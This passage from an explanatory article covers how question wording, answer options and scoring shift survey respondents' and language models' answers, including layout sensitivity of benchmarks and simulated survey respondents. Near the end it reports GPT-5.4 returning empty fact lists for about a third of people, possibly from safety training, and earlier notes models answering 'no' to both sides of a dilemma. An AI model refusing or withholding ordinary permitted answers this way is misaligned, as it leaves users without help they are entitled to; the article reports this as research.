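The effect of payment is the better evidence about memory. A minute leaves little time to look anything up. The researchers also encouraged every group to guess, so the paid group's advantage should not come from guessing more. The simplest explanation is that payment led people to search their memories for longer or reason more carefully about the options. The gain was largest among people who said they followed politics "some of the time", whose average rose from 3.9 to 5.2. Those who hardly followed it did not improve, perhaps because they had little knowledge to recall.

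The 24-hour groups could look up the answers or ask someone, as Prior and Lupia intended. They call this condition a "knowledge hunt", and it measures how well people can find political information. The 24% gain is therefore not an estimate of what people had in memory. The pattern of gains also suggests that the condition measured an ability separate from recall. Among people aged 60 and over, payment alone had no clear effect, but unpaid extra time raised the average from 4.6 to 6.3.

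These effects sound bigger when reported as percentage gains. Payment in the one-minute condition added half a question, raising the average score from 32% to 36%. A post on Good Authority, a political science site, points out that a pessimist could accept the results and still say that Americans don't know much about politics, since even the best group got only 5 or 6 of the 14 questions right. Prior and Lupia showed that ordinary surveys underestimate what people can recall, but offering a dollar did not get people to answer most of the missed questions correctly.

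### Does "don't know" mean don't know?

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option on factual questions. Jeffery Mondak argued that the option hides knowledge, and hides more of it for some people than for others. Suppose two people each have a vague idea of the answer. The bolder one guesses and is sometimes right, while the more cautious one says "don't know" and never scores, so the survey partly measures personality. Mondak recommended leaving the option out, as educational testers do. In an experiment he ran with Belinda Davis, discouraging "don't know" answers raised the number of correct answers by 10–15%.

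Some increase is inevitable, though, because people who are made to choose will sometimes guess correctly. Suppose 20 people say "don't know" to a four-option question and an interviewer then presses them for an answer. Guessing alone would produce 5 correct answers on average. If 11 people answer correctly, the guessing formula implies that 8 of them knew the answer after all.

Most of the evidence that accounts for lucky guesses goes against Mondak. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2008) found little sign of partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. *A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) reports Luskin and Bullock's estimate that only about 3% of these answers conceal knowledge. Stephen Jessee found that personality does not predict who says "don't know", which undermines the claim that the option penalises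 cautious people. Shen and colleagues note that others still maintain that the option hides more knowledge in some kinds of people than in others. If the average is as low as 3%, the option could make a large difference only to a fairly small group.

Opinion questions seem to differ from factual ones, since pressing people who say they have no opinion produces meaningful answers. An undecided person can form a view on the spot from what they already believe, but people can't work out a fact like the chief justice's name that way.

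The share of people who answer "don't know" also partly indicates how sure the others are. In *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021), which covers 161 questions from 11 surveys, that share explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the others were. When many people say "don't know", the rest are often unsure too, so a survey that counts their correct answers as knowledge is probably counting some guesses.

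### Facts that favour one party

People may also give wrong answers because they like them better. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In the 1988 ANES survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Such gaps are usually smaller. Across 187 questions from 47 surveys, Roush and Sood found an average gap of about 6.5 points. On roughly 30% of the questions, the party with more reason to like the correct answer was less likely to know it.

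Even a small gap could mean that the parties' supporters hold different beliefs, or only that they answer differently. To distinguish these possibilities, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, gave people a reason to be accurate. They asked partisans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and compared errors that flattered a person's own party with errors that did not. Across surveys in 2004 and 2008, flattering errors led by 11.5 points without payment and by 6.1 points with it. In 2008 they also tried a free alternative, a message stressing that it was "really important" to answer accurately. The results that year, as percentages of answers, were:

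| | Flattering errors | Correct | Unflattering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| Message about accuracy | 34.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 |

The message reduced the bias about as much as the money did, from about 10 points to under 4, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers. People made fewer errors in their own party's favour and more in the other direction, so the message cannot have brought out much hidden knowledge. Payment did somewhat better, raising correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across the two surveys combined.

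Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also found that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The gap shrank further in an experiment where they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Many people who give a partisan answer are evidently aware that they don't know the right one.

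Researchers disagree about who produces the partisan gaps. One explanation, called cheerleading, is that people who know an unwelcome fact deliberately deny it to support their side. The other is that people who don't know the fact guess in their party's favour. Prior and colleagues favoured cheerleading because incentives reduced bias only among people with high general political knowledge. That evidence is indirect, since someone can know a lot about politics without knowing how large the federal debt is.

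Shen and colleagues, one of whom worked on that study, now blame guessing. In 2017 they asked nine questions on contested facts, such as where Barack Obama was born, in several formats. People were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party if the survey had no "don't know" option and did nothing to discourage guessing. The gap was 21 points when the survey offered "don't know" and asked people not to guess. Another version had people rate each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true) and counted only complete certainty in the right direction as knowledge. This roughly halved the remaining gap.

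Requiring certainty can shrink a gap simply by making almost everyone fail. In a second survey by Shen and colleagues, the gap on three of four questions fell from about 9 points to 2 or less when only correct answers given with certainty counted. But among people for whom the right answer was unwelcome, the share who passed also fell, from around 20% to about 1% or less, which left almost no room for a gap. Better evidence is that scores from the formats that discouraged guessing were more closely related to education, interest in politics and voting, as a measure of political knowledge should be. The average correlation was 0.11 in the format that most encouraged guessing, 0.30 in the multiple-choice format that least encouraged it, and 0.35 when certainty was required.

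## Do language models show the same answering biases as people?

In split-ballot experiments, each person sees only one version of a question, because anyone who saw both would notice and might adjust their answers. A model carries nothing over between separate runs, so researchers can ask the same model both versions thousands of times. In these tests, format changes models' answers a great deal, but their biases only weakly resemble people's. Models also react to changes that people ignore, and the direction of their biases differs between models.

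### Typos as a control

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2023. They chose five effects from human surveys: acquiescence (the tendency to agree), and the effects of asking about "forbidding" rather than "allowing" something, changing the order of options, adding a middle option, and removing "don't know". They tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation on 2,578 pairs of questions. No model matched the human pattern on all five effects.

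The researchers also made changes that don't affect people's answers, such as adding typos, and every model reacted to some of them. A model with a human-like bias would have to ignore these changes too. Suppose a model chooses an option 10 percentage points more often when it comes first. If a few typos also shift its answers by 10 points, the order effect may show only that the model's answers are unstable, even if order shifts people's answers in the same direction.

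Training chatbots on human ratings of their answers made them less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to the ones that don't, according to the summary of the 2023 results in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026).

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran a similar test on nine later models. They altered each of 62 World Values Survey questions in eleven ways and asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The table shows the share of questions for which a model's distribution of answers stayed exactly the same after a change. The figures come from *QSTN* by Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), which describes software for running such surveys.

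| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Keyboard typos | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 73% | 58% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 39% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 2% |

Larger models gave more stable answers, but typos changed Gemini's answers slightly more than reversing the options did. The measure can overstate the instability of models that answer partly at random, because 25 new answers to an unchanged question would often differ a little too, so some of the small models' instability is probably randomness.

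The order effect is more than randomness, because all nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer over 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. People also favour later options when they hear them, but favour earlier ones when they read them. Models process text in order, as listeners do, but newer models don't all favour the last option. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In yes/no questions, Google's models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable order effect favoured the last. Some models switched direction when the options had different labels.

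### Do models lean towards yes or no?

People tend to agree with statements, so a model with the same bias should say "yes" too often. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, using 37,975 question variants in English, German and Polish. The questions were about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

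Braun's published counts only partly support that conclusion. A model with a settled view should say "no" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", which makes 3,394 noes over the 3,394 English questions. GPT-4o gave slightly more, 3,453, but the other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they leaned towards "yes". Braun instead compared the noes to "do you disagree?" with how often the model chose the second option, such as "void", in the neutral version. These are opposite answers, because "no, I don't disagree" means "valid".

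In English, all five models rejected the suggested answer more often than in the neutral version, whether that meant answering "no" or "yes". This may be partly because the neutral version always listed the same option first.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also found a lean towards "no" in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, which gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models. Most of the models, but not the people, had this lean and so reversed their advice when the question changed direction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it, the person gets no usable advice.

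A wider range of models shows no common bias towards "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements containing words like "probably" and "must". They measured bias as accuracy when "yes" was correct minus accuracy when "no" was correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model scored +0.84, while a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family scored −0.57. The researchers turned thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) off or down wherever they could, so the figures describe quick answers.

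A model may also say "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" because it favours the word "no", favours the second option, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels, in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a bias towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21.

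GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased in the yes/no test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A bias towards affirmative verdicts is closer to human acquiescence than a preference for a particular word is, and the usual check of reversing the question did not detect it.

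These biases mostly disappeared on dilemmas where a model's separate ratings showed a clear preference, and were largest where it was nearly undecided. Krosnick and Schuman found that people who are certain of their opinions are not consistently less susceptible to such biases. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because someone certain about an issue can still be near the border between two answers, while Huang measured how far each model was from that border.

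### Getting an answer out of a simulated respondent

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person by traits such as age, education and politics, and ask the model how that person would answer. They then have to convert the model's output into one of the survey's options, and the method they choose can change the result.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for generating survey answers, using American and German political surveys, ten open models and 32 million simulated answers. A popular method takes the probabilities of the first token the model would write. Others restrict the model to the permitted options, ask it for a percentage for each option, or let it write freely and then have it classify its own text.

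First-token probabilities generally predicted individuals' answers least accurately and were the most sensitive to layout. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured how closely the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model could output only permitted options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely first. First-token probabilities therefore make these models look far more sensitive to layout than their free text does.

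Free-form answers also worked well in Huang's dilemmas. Models stated a decision in their own words, and two judge models from different developers agreed on how to classify 99.3% of the decisions. The decisions also closely matched the models' separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

The best method depends on whether the researcher wants to predict individuals' answers or the spread of opinion in a group. In Ahnert's study, asking the model for percentages did consistently well for groups. The two aims can conflict. Suppose five out of ten people say "yes" in a survey. With one prompt, the model might predict five yeses, which matches the overall split, but be wrong about four of the people. With another, it might predict eight yeses and be wrong about only three people, but overstate support by 30 points.

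In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. On the question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, prompts written like a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals by 0.046, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also moved its overall distribution of answers further from the respondents' actual distribution.

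The gain was less certain than in the invented example, because the measure of agreement can rise when predictions become more spread out, and Claude's squared errors did not fall. A follow-up suggested that the formal wording had distorted the distribution, while listing the person's details as labelled fields had improved it. This conflict was also unusual, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in the distribution across models and prompts brought it closer to the real answers.

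The models had more trouble predicting people who took no side. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The models predicted this answer for 0% to 5% of them. The models overused the middle option on the other question, so they were not avoiding the middle of the scale in general. Huang and Lee suggest that some people choose "neither" because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers a position from each profile. This is a guess, since they did not ask the respondents what they meant.

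### Is there anything in a model like effort or politeness?

The comparison between people and models works better for some of the four stages of answering than for others.

Models resemble people most closely in how they understand questions. People often take "is it not correct that...?" as an invitation to say "yes", and some models answer as if they do too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 24% of Hasan and colleagues' questions when the questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 85% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". A model could learn this from conversations in its training data. Ambiguous material also seems to affect both people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that rewording the instructions generally changed models' labels more often on texts that human coders disagreed about, although the pattern varied between models.

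Models are less like people in how they remember earlier questions. An earlier question can influence a person for the rest of an interview, but it can influence a model only if it is still in the prompt. Kreutner and colleagues tested this by simulating how 7,530 survey participants rated their feelings towards 16 groups. Llama-3.3-70B's answers were about 8% closer to the real distributions when all the questions were in one prompt than when each was asked in a fresh conversation.

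The same experiment gave little sign of fatigue. Nine of the ten models matched the real distributions better when the 16 questions came one after another in a single conversation than when each question came alone. Sixteen questions is a short survey, but models don't get tired between runs.

People also use shortcuts to save effort. A model cannot save effort this way, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. The nearest equivalent to effort is thinking, which lets a model compute more before it answers. If a lack of effort caused the biases, thinking should remove them.

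Thinking before answering removed some of the biases. In Huang's dilemmas, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall lean towards "no" by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum thinking nearly eliminated the effect of option order but not the effect of the answer word. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 but no further. A low-effort setting may produce no thinking, as it did in 96.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. In Ahnert's simulated surveys, thinking did not consistently bring answers closer to people's.

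Politeness is a poor explanation for the yes/no results, since it should make models say "yes" and about half of Hasan's models leaned toward "no". Rupprecht and colleagues also told models that the question was very important to their research and that the models had better not refuse to answer, which might move a polite respondent. Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B refused more often with this appeal than without it.

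Models can give answers that make them look good. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, who reported human-like social desirability in models' answers to personality questionnaires. A person may answer this way to impress an interviewer, while a model may do so because people rated such answers highly during training. The questionnaire answers would look the same in either case.

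The models' biases look least like human psychology when the models choose a response. A preference for the word "no", regardless of its meaning, can be explained without attitudes or motives. It could simply be an output pattern left over from training.

Researchers can test this by comparing versions of a model at different stages of training. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning probably causes the lean towards "no". Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give more weight to the initial training on text, though they studied biases in decision-making more broadly. Both could be right about different biases. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1,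 and the effect did not differ systematically between models prompted to play a kind of person and models fine-tuned to do so. The paper therefore attributes the effect to the underlying model. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the result cannot show which earlier stage produced the bias.

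## How much do test scores depend on prompt layout and answer format?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and developers use benchmark scores to compare language models and track their progress. Benchmark answers are right or wrong, so a change of format can raise or lower a model's score. The score also depends on how the evaluator collects and marks the answers, and some of the largest recorded format effects came from the marking, while the model's written answers hardly changed.

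### The same prompt in different layouts

An evaluator who wants a model to answer questions about a passage might label the parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", put the labels in capitals, or separate the parts with a vertical bar instead of a line break. These choices should not affect the model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much they do, using a tool named FormatSpread. The tool breaks a prompt template into labels, the punctuation after each label, the spacing between parts and, for lists, the style of numbering. It makes new layouts by swapping these features for common alternatives without changing the words. It then tests a random sample of layouts and reports the lowest and highest accuracy. The difference between the two is the spread.

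Running every layout on every question would take too much compute, so FormatSpread tries layouts on small batches of questions and uses the results so far to give more questions to the promising layouts. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst.

In an extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, varied by 76 percentage points on one task between equivalent prompt layouts. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median spread between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. These figures are not directly comparable, because a spread can only grow as the evaluator tries more layouts.

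### Has sensitivity to layout shrunk?

At first, making models larger did not make their scores less sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on Llama 2 chat models, in which the 70-billion-parameter version's scores varied slightly more across prompts than the 7-billion-parameter version's. The larger model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

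Many tests begin with a few solved examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating these examples, using 30 different punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to mathematics, accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", which was far below its average of 69% over all 30 characters. Specifying the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points, so part of the problem may have been telling where one example ended and the next began.

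Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested later models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They added stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to the prompts, put typos and spacing errors in words, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many points some of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Padding | Damaged words | Paraphrase |
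|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, but lowered those of the six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) by between 5 and 22. Damaged words lowered every model's score by similar amounts. The altered questions nearly always kept the information needed to answer them, though people would presumably lose some marks on misspelt questions too. Reasoning before answering helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

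GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is an exception among newer models, perhaps because it ran with minimal thinking. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.5, write short programs to solve 436 problems in atmospheric science, then gave them five paraphrases of each problem. No model's accuracy changed significantly.

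The leading models therefore seem much less sensitive to stray punctuation than the models of 2023 were. None of these studies tested the same layouts on both generations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. There is no sign of a similar improvement with typos.

### How much of the effect comes from the scoring?

Scoring by first-token probabilities can exaggerate the effect of layout in tests, as it did in simulated surveys. Suppose a prompt leads a model to begin its reply with "The answer is". The model might give a probability of 97% to "The", 1% to "B" and 0.5% to "C", even if its full sentence would end in C. The evaluator would record B because it is the most probable letter. A small change of layout can change which letter ranks highest without affecting the written answer.

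Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used 12 prompt templates to compare scoring by option probabilities with having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the full answer against the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores by option probabilities ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. When Gemini checked its full answers, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Scores on mathematics problems were similarly stable when software that recognises equivalent expressions, rather than a model, checked the answers.

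Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of the scoring. That seems right for average scores but too strong for individual answers. They had people mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. An average can stay steady while many answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

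We can't tell how much of the 2023 spreads came from scoring errors and how much from changed answers, because Sclar and colleagues scored by option probabilities or by matching the start of the output. Either method can miss a correct answer that begins in an unexpected way.

### Does demanding structured output lower accuracy?

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a fixed structure, such as the JSON data format. If the model gets the structure wrong, the evaluator's software may mark a correct answer as an error. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares five output formats across four models and seven tasks, with 140,000 answers in total. Differences in accuracy between formats largely matched differences in how often software could read the output.

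Commercial chatbots also make formatting mistakes. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about same-day news and allowed up to three retries when an answer was malformed. Even so, in 9% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot had found the right information but gave its answer in a form the software could not score.

Some answer formats also require a separate skill. When Ran and colleagues required a program instead of a prose answer, scores changed by no more than about 3 points for models that could write working programs. Two ClimateGPT models, which specialise in climate science, scored between 1% and 3% with programs and did better in prose, so their low scores partly reflect poor programming ability.

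### What do the answer options give away?

Multiple-choice options can help a model in ways other than blind guessing. The model can rule out implausible options, try each one in an equation, or calculate a wrong value and pick the nearest one listed. The right option may also stand out from the wrong ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version where chance is 10%. This shows that the options contain clues, but a model taking the test normally may not use them all. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

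Ran and colleagues measured how much answer options help models, using 670 atmospheric-science problems from an existing benchmark. Models either chose from four options or wrote a program that calculated the answer. The table shows the percentage correct. Scores in the middle column include the standard correction for random guessing, and scores in the last column count any calculated answer within 20% of the right value as correct.

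| Model | Four options | Corrected for guessing | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 |

Even after both allowances, scores with options were 20 to 39 points higher. Part of the gap came from faulty answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates narrowed the gap to between 12 and 27 points. The options also helped when models miscalculated. When a model's calculated answer was far off, its multiple-choice response often contained the same wrong value and then chose the nearest option. For the weakest models, some of the gap may reflect trouble with programming.

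Chandak and colleagues avoid the programming problem with answer matching. The model answers each question in its own words, without seeing options, and a second model checks the answer against the key. On 126 questions from GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best models got about 60%. The researchers kept only questions that had a single right answer and made sense without the options, which removed more than half of the original set.

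The same researchers also compared formats question by question on hard mathematics problems. They measured how well each format agreed with correct marking of the model's free answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right answers to problems it could not solve without seeing the options. Showing the options one at a time and asking whether each was correct gave almost the same accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%. Its agreement was only 0.43, however, so two formats can give nearly the same score while crediting the model with different questions.

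The news study found a smaller gap. Suzgun and colleagues put about 150 questions from one day to six chatbots and collected 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. By the guessing formula, luck would account for only about 3 of those 16 points. The chatbots could search the web, so the options may have helped them choose between sources. Options can also show how specific the answer should be, which would raise scores without revealing anything about the fact itself.

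### Option position and letters

Models prefer certain positions and labels on opinion questions, and the same preferences distort test scores. A model that always picks A gets full marks on a test where the right answer is always A, and half marks on a two-option test that presents each question in both orders, regardless of what it knows. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents each pair of sentences in both orders and reports how consistent the model's choices are. Rotating the right answer through the positions, as Suzgun and colleagues did, stops a fixed preference from inflating the average score, but the preference can still cause errors.

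Using both orders can also reveal knowledge that a bias hides. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 when the better sentence is A, and 0.7 when the better sentence is B. It picks A both times, so it seems unable to tell which sentence is better, but it is less sure of A when A is wrong. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, in effect multiplies the probabilities of the two right answers (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and compares the result with the product for the two wrong ones (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The first product is larger, so the model passes. Similarly, the model that answered YES to every logic problem was less inclined to do so when the conclusion was invalid.

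### Measuring probabilities or asking for a judgement

An evaluator can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or by asking it which sentence is better English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, the best of them from the GPT-3.5 generation. The tasks were predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging the grammar of sentences presented singly or in pairs.

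Comparing a model's probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking it for a judgement. The answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the task moved further from plain word prediction. When asked, a model must both favour the better sentence and report that preference, and it can fail at the second step. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong judgement does not prove that the model lacks grammatical knowledge.

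Results from larger models have weakened the case for judging models by their probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 models on sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Every model did better than chance when judged by its probabilities. When asked directly, the small models did worse than they had by that measure, but the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family did much better.

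Pasternak thinks comparing probabilities is unreliable here because models rarely emphasise a word unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable. He tested this by marking the emphasis with random symbols, which are even less natural. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with probabilities, and asking the model did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests what a sentence implies beyond its literal meaning, found no consistent advantage for either method. Pasternak compares the two methods to producing and understanding language in people, and sees no need to treat either as the true measure of what a model knows.

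### Asking for everything a model knows

In all these formats, the evaluator decides which facts to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead names a subject and asks for every fact the model knows about it. Its benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. The model lists short facts such as "Oasis, first gig at, the Boardwalk", and a second model checks the list against Wikipedia and web pages. Precision is the share of the listed facts that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the list covers. The second model agreed with human markers only about 80% of the time.

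In runs on 500 of the subjects in September and October 2026, none of the 20 models had a recall above 35%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, with 64.0% precision. GPT-5.4 had a lower recall of 26.4% but a higher precision of 84.4%.

Low recall is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because it may store facts it does not list. The standard prompt suggests listing 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects but only 5 to 10 for less popular ones, while the sources contain about 110 facts per subject on average. Claude Opus 4.6 listed 11 facts per subject with little thinking and 23 with a lot, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%. More thinking made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, more than for any other kind of subject. These empty lists may be a side effect of safety training.

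A required structure can limit the content of an answer as well as its form. In one version, Giordano and Razniewski allowed only relations from a fixed list based on Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web data. This excluded facts that fit none of the listed relations, however well the model knew them. GPT-5.4's precision was 84%, but its recall was only 12%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, works out to 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the open prompt. Dropping the list but keeping the vocabulary restored much of the recall.

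### Do rankings change too?

A format can change the ranking of models if it lowers some scores more than others, especially when the scores are close. If it lowered every model's score by the same amount, the benchmark would be harder but the ranking would stay the same.

Changing the prompt layout can change how models rank. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, a different layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in about three-quarters of those reversals. Su and colleagues could put any model they compared in first place by choosing the character that separates examples. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though some of these were swaps between models that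 were nearly tied.

Scoring a model's full answers instead of its option probabilities makes rankings depend less on the prompt template. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings from different templates agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, scoring full answers raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order still depended a good deal on the template.

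Removing the options has mixed effects on rankings. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank significantly, with some commercial chat models rising and some open-weight models falling. In the atmospheric-science comparison, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with options and 7 points lower when both had to calculate their answers. The six news chatbots stayed in the same order whichever model marked the answers. The weaker chatbots generally lost more (22 points for GPT-4o mini, 11 for Gemini 3 Pro), so removing the options mostly widened existing gaps.

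## Which facts does a model store but fail to recall when asked?

Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI about each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts in ten ways, to separate the facts a model lacks from those it has stored but fails to produce. The strongest models could produce nearly every fact when given the passage it came from. Without the passage, they failed at least one of four simple questions on a quarter to a third of the facts.

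### Ten questions about one fact

Each fact links two things. Calderon and colleagues use "subject" for the one that appears first in the Wikipedia text and "object" for the other. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. The article names Love and Money first, so the band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a model *encodes* a fact, meaning that it has stored the fact in its parameters. In one, the model receives the article up to the words "along with bassist" and must continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage with a question in place of the unfinished ending. The passages are about 100 words long and never contain the answer. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of these tasks. Researchers could also look for the fact in a model's hidden states, but using the model's answers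 let them test models whose parameters are not public.

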